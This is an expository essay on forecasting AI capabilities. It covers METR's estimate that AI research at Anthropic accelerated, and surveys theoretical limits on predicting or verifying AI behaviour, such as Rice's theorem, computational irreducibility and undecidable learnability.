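METR also spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data and staff. Using Anthropic's version of the capability index, including results for unreleased models, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other methods gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's own acceleration looks larger because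 the company had been progressing relatively slowly before.

METR judges overall that the models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This was faster than well-informed people had expected. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI timelines, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

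The cause is much less certain than the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it, which counts against one of the possibilities Todd raised in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9, it would have been about 1.2 without that help. But METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's employees disagreed. In informal polls, some thought AI had made progress as much as 12 times faster. METR gave these answers little weight, and found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work on their own.

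nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that the author still updates, offers a different explanation. The acceleration of 2024 came mostly from OpenAI, whose progress roughly doubled in speed when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic showed no such change then, but its own pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by a similar factor. Coding agents can't have caused the first acceleration, because they weren't good enough in 2024, so the second may simply be the same change of training method reaching Anthropic later.

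If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at about its present speed until someone finds another method as important as reasoning training. If METR is right about AI's contribution, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to this over the next year. Outsiders can't easily decide between the two because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could also speed up its competitors' progress.

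## What computability theory and computational irreducibility rule out

Trade secrets and changing training recipes make forecasting hard in practice. But some researchers argue that nobody could reliably predict what a sufficiently capable AI system will do, however much information they had. Most of their arguments rest on theorems, so these arguments apply only if real networks and forecasts meet the theorems' conditions.

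### Rice's theorem

For each input, a program either gives an output or runs forever. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns properties that depend only on which outputs go with which inputs. Adding any two whole numbers correctly is such a property, but having 48 layers isn't. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly report, for every possible program, whether it has the property. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

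The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can always tell whether a given program will finish on a given input. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when run on its own text. D runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. D would then finish on its own text exactly when it didn't, so H can't exist.

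Now suppose someone had a perfect checker for addition. To find out whether a program A finishes on an input i, they could write a new program T that takes two numbers, runs A on i, ignores the result and then adds the two numbers. If A finishes, T adds correctly. If A runs forever, T never answers. The checker's verdict on T would settle whether A finishes, and since this would work for every A and i, the checker can't exist either. For another property, replace the addition step with a program that has the property. (If a program that never answers already has the property, apply the argument to its opposite.)

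*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI safety. No single procedure can decide for every AI model whether its outputs meet a given non-trivial standard. The same reasoning applies to deciding whether a model has a capability, such as translating or proving theorems.

However, the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that it is still possible to judge a particular program correctly. The proof needs a checker that can handle T, which may contain any program. A developer can use methods that work only for one network, or choose a design that makes a proof easier. Melo and colleagues recommend the second option, using architectures that are guaranteed to halt.

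Many questions about capabilities also fall outside Rice's theorem because they include a time limit. Two programs can give the same outputs at different speeds, so whether a program passes an exam within an hour depends on more than its inputs and outputs. Anyone can find out by running the program on the exam for an hour.

### A fixed network with bounded input

A trained network that reads at most 1,000 tokens and produces one token always finishes, after a number of operations fixed by its architecture. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so someone could answer any question about its behaviour by trying them all.

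The question is decidable by testing every input, but there are far too many inputs to test. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 inputs. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had tested 10^20 inputs a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^17 seconds ago, together they would have tested about 10^118 inputs, or one in every 10^4882.

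Cleverer methods can avoid testing every input, but they can't be fast in every case unless some long-standing assumptions in computer science are wrong. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformers that accept or reject a text, and asked whether a given transformer accepts any text. With a modest limit on the text's length, the problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed text can be checked quickly, but no known method quickly finds one the transformer accepts in every case. If the limit can be astronomically large, the time needed in the worst case provably grows faster than any power of the size of the problem.

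If the text can be any length, the problem can be undecidable, at least if the network's numerical precision grows with the text. With fixed precision, the problem is decidable because the network can distinguish only a limited number of situations. A very long text must therefore contain passages whose removal wouldn't change the network's output.

To prove that these problems are hard, Sälzer and colleagues designed transformers that accept a text only if it describes a correct solution to a tiling puzzle, in which neighbouring tiles must match. Finding an accepted text is then as hard as solving the puzzle. Networks trained on ordinary text may or may not be much easier to analyse. The proofs also use a form of attention that draws only on the highest-scoring tokens, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to the usual form.

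These limits matter most to someone who needs a guarantee for every input. A capability is usually measured as an average over a stated kind of task, and a tester can estimate that average from a sample. A model's score on 1,000 randomly chosen questions will usually be within about three percentage points of its average over all questions of that kind, whether there are a million possible questions or 10^5000.

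Sampling requires a trained model, and a forecaster usually wants an answer before training. Rice's theorem doesn't rule that out either, because a training run with fixed data, seed and number of steps is a program that always finishes. A forecaster could learn what the run produces by carrying it out, but the purpose of a forecast is to avoid that expense.

### Unlimited memory and steps

Language models increasingly work as agents that write notes, store files and continue for a long time, so a limit of 1,000 tokens may seem artificial. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, show that the power of such a system depends heavily on how it handles text that no longer fits in the model's context window, the stretch of text that it can read at once. They keep the network, its precision and its window fixed:

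| Treatment of text beyond the window | What the system can compute |
|---|---|
| A summary replaces older text | At most what a machine with a fixed amount of memory can |
| The window slides along, and the model adds one token to the end at each step | What a machine with memory proportional to the input can |
| The model can add two tokens at a step, or read and write external memory | Anything a computer with unlimited memory can |

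A system of the first kind can't reliably tell whether two arbitrarily long passages are identical. Systems in the last row are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) gets a similar result by letting the window itself grow with the memory a computation needs.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, showed that Llama 4, an open model from Meta, can run any program if the text it works on can grow without limit. They wrote a universal machine, one that can imitate any program, as 1,857 rules for replacing symbols, and found a fixed prompt that makes the model apply every rule correctly. Under the same condition, no procedure can determine for every starting text whether the model will ever stop.

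Lewandowski and colleagues got the same result from randomly initialised networks, training only a translation between the machine's symbols and the network's inputs and outputs. Universality is almost useless for predicting capabilities, because even an untrained network can have it. In their view, training changes how easily people can get the computation they want.

Real agents also have finite memory. If an agent makes no random choices and has s bits of memory in total, it can be in at most 2^s states. After that many steps, it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. Whether it halts is therefore decidable, though the number of steps may be astronomical. If the developer stops every task after a million steps, a tester needs to run each task for at most a million steps.

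Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that any single finite system is decidable, though often only with more computation than is feasible, but objects that an advanced AI may rewrite itself. No algorithm can determine, for every system and every way of modifying it, whether a safety property will survive the next change. This follows from Rice's theorem and, like that theorem, does not rule out proofs about particular cases. A developer could allow only changes that come with a machine-checkable proof that the property survives. The system would then miss some harmless improvements because nobody could find a proof for them, and Gumbau Mezquita counts such restrictions as a loss of generality.

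### Processes without shortcuts

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), the physicist Stephen Wolfram gives a different reason for pessimism, which also applies to finite systems. He argues that trained networks get their power from computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its state after n steps much faster than running all n steps. A pattern that repeats every ten steps is reducible, since its state after 1,000,003 steps is the same as after three.

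*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) formally defines irreducibility in terms of how the required time grows with the number of steps, n, so the definition doesn't apply to a single result, which a program could have stored. Theories of this kind also ignore constant factors, because a more elaborate machine can speed up nearly any computation by a fixed factor. Irreducibility in this sense would therefore not rule out a forecast that used 1% of a training run's compute, which would be extremely useful to a developer. Zwirn and Delahaye call Wolfram's view that most complex systems are irreducible a conjecture.

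Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells containing 0s and 1s, where each cell's new value at each step depends on its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Rule 110 must be irreducible because it can simulate any computer, so a general shortcut for it would speed up every computation. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 if the three old values were 111, 100 or 001, and 0 otherwise. Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, and nobody knows whether it is irreducible.

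Even so, some facts about rule 146 are easy to predict. For example, solid blocks of 1s shrink at every step. Five 1s surrounded by 0s become 1011101 and then 100010001, so the block goes from five cells to three to one. Three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s in the row before, so a block of three after ten steps must come from a block of 23 in the starting row. If that row is random, the chance of 23 adjacent 1s at a given place is one in 8.4 million. A forecaster can work this out without running the rule, although the rest of the row may be as hard to predict as it looks.

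In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched systematically for such simplifications. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, kept only part of the information about each block, and checked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. For example, if blocks of three cells in rule 146 count as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow the simple rule 128. The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. It failed for rule 30, which also looks random, though it might have succeeded with more computing power.

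Their result for rule 110 is less impressive. They can predict that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row, but this is seldom useful to know. They also point out that running rule 110 and rule 128 side by side in the same cells gives an irreducible system with a more interesting predictable part. A system's irreducibility therefore doesn't settle whether a particular large-scale quantity is predictable.

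### Wolfram's account of training

Wolfram replaced neural networks with grids of cells in which each cell, at each step, can follow either of two rules, such as rules 4 and 146. He trained them by switching the rule at one randomly chosen place at a time and keeping the change unless it made the result worse. One task was to make a pattern that starts from a single cell die out after exactly 50 steps. The method succeeded easily, and different random choices led to different solutions, most of them complicated. Wolfram could construct a simple solution by placing the second rule in one well-chosen spot, but training normally didn't find it.

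He concludes that training works by sampling complicated computations until it finds some that happen to perform the task. If so, there is usually no short explanation of how a trained network works, and developers have to choose between a system they can predict and one that makes full use of computation.

These experiments show that training can succeed without producing a simple mechanism. They don't prove that the solutions are irreducible, since a process that looks complicated can still have a shortcut. The task probably matters too. Surviving for exactly 50 steps has no underlying rule to discover, but modular addition does, and researchers could describe the solution networks learned for it in a few lines of trigonometry.

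Wolfram also says that irreducible systems always contain pockets of reducibility, which he calls an important loophole. Similarly, the pressure of a gas is predictable even though nobody can follow its molecules. He mentions the smooth training curves of large networks as a possible case, and wonders whether such regularities will concern anything people care about.

Researchers can use a scaling law to forecast pretraining loss, although they can't use it to forecast the individual weights. The theory of irreducibility doesn't predict which abilities follow a similarly usable trend, so researchers can find out only by experiment, as Lourie's group did for 46 tasks.

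The philosopher Mark Bedau's idea of weak emergence is closely related. A large-scale property of a system is weakly emergent if people can derive it from the system's small-scale rules and starting conditions only by simulating the system. This condition is much stronger than the one for emergent abilities in language models, which requires only that extrapolation from smaller models fails. An ability would be weakly emergent in Bedau's sense if no forecast could reveal it using less computation than the training run.

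Showing that an ability is computationally irreducible would mean ruling out every shortcut for predicting it, and nobody has done so for any ability of a language model. Some cases that once looked irreducible turned out to have shortcuts. Aoyama's group found one for predicting when induction heads form, and He's group found one for predicting which frequencies a simple network uses for addition.

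### Agents smarter than the forecaster

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a short proof that doesn't rely on the theory of computation. Suppose a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. So nobody can precisely and consistently predict the system's specific actions, even if they know its goals.

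The proof is only as rigorous as its definition of "smarter". *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a later survey, marks it as less than rigorous for this reason. Someone could run an exact copy of the system with the same inputs and random seed, and read off its decision. They would have predicted the original's decision without becoming any smarter, unless the copy counts as part of the person. The proof is also about predicting every decision, so it doesn't rule out predicting some of them. For example, an amateur can't foresee all the moves of a strong chess program but can be nearly certain that it will take an undefended queen.

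Chess also shows how much easier it can be to predict an outcome than the moves that lead to it. Yampolskiy notes that the developers of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, didn't know which moves it would choose, only that it would try to win. Its opponents could have estimated its chances too. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

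1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 1,000 points, this gives 0.997. A spectator who can't guess a single move can still forecast the result almost perfectly.

Contributors to Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, call this Vingean uncertainty. The more capable an agent is, the less confident an observer should be about its exact actions, and the more confident about where they will lead. The term is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote that authors trying to imagine a world with superhuman intelligence ran into "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, had described the same combination of unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes in 2008. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance.

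A capability forecast predicts outcomes, so Yampolskiy's proof hardly affects it. But the idea of Vingean uncertainty isn't enough to produce one. To predict that a chess program will win, a spectator needs to know its goal and its rating, and the rating comes from past games. For an AI system that doesn't exist yet, the equivalent of the rating is what the forecaster is trying to find out.

The method also works best where people know all the rules. In chess, for example, no player can win with a move that the rules don't allow. In a less well understood field, such as human psychology, a very capable system might succeed in a way that no person had imagined or would recognise in advance. Arbital calls this strong cognitive uncontainability. A forecaster who lists the known ways to achieve something, and finds that a system can't use any of them, may therefore underestimate the system. Physical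 laws still set some upper limits. For example, even an arbitrarily intelligent chemist can't turn lead into gold using only ordinary chemical reactions.

### Undecidable learnability

The remaining theorems are about whether learning can succeed at all. *Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) describes a 2019 proof by Ben-David and colleagues that the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether a certain problem is learnable. In that problem, the learner sees random samples and has to choose, from a given family of functions, one whose average value is close to the highest possible. The answer depends on the size of the continuum, the infinite set of points on a line, and the axioms don't determine that size. No computer stores a continuum of points, so the result is very far from practical training.

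Caro's proofs use only whole numbers and functions that a computer can evaluate. They concern the standard theory of learning to sort inputs into two groups. In this theory, a class of functions is learnable if some number of random examples, fixed in advance, is enough to find a rule that is probably almost as accurate as the best function in the class. A class is learnable only if it has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way.

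Caro builds a class of functions from an arbitrary program M. Each function labels the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with 0s and 1s, using finitely many 1s, and must label n with 0 if M has finished within n steps. If M finishes after three steps, for example, only the labels of 0, 1 and 2 can vary, so the class contains eight functions, has VC dimension 3 and is learnable. If M never finishes, every label can vary freely, so examples give no information about numbers the learner hasn't seen, and the class is not learnable. A procedure that could decide learnability for every such class would therefore solve the halting problem.

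A second construction makes a class that is learnable if and only if a chosen system of axioms is consistent, meaning it contains no contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. If the chosen system is of this kind, the class is learnable, but nobody can prove this within the system.

The set of functions that an ordinary neural network architecture can represent is learnable in the theory's sense, because it is finite. Seven billion weights of 16 bits each can take at most 2^112,000,000,000 combinations of values, so an architecture of this size has a VC dimension of at most 112 billion. But the guarantee of learnability is of little use to a forecaster, because it might require more than 100 billion labelled examples and wouldn't identify which abilities a network will acquire from fewer.

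The theory also allows the learner unlimited computation, so it does not cover the kind of delay that gradient descent shows on sparse parity. Caro sets such difficulties aside and concludes that, in practice, researchers usually choose from classes of functions they already know to be learnable, and that no general method can extend that list.

### Guarantees, costs and averages

Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that impossibility results based on deduction, such as Rice's theorem, rule out 100% guarantees of security. The results on learnability similarly apply to methods that must be right in every case, including cases constructed to defeat them. The theorems don't cover a forecaster who accepts occasional errors and deals only with networks trained in familiar ways.

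The amount of computation required is a more serious barrier. Nobody can test 10^5000 inputs, and if some abilities really can't be predicted by any shortcut, developers can only learn about them by doing the training run. Random sampling can estimate a model's average performance without testing every input, but it can easily miss rare events. If a model does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a tester would need billions of random inputs to have a good chance of seeing it, even if developers had predicted the model's average score to within a point.
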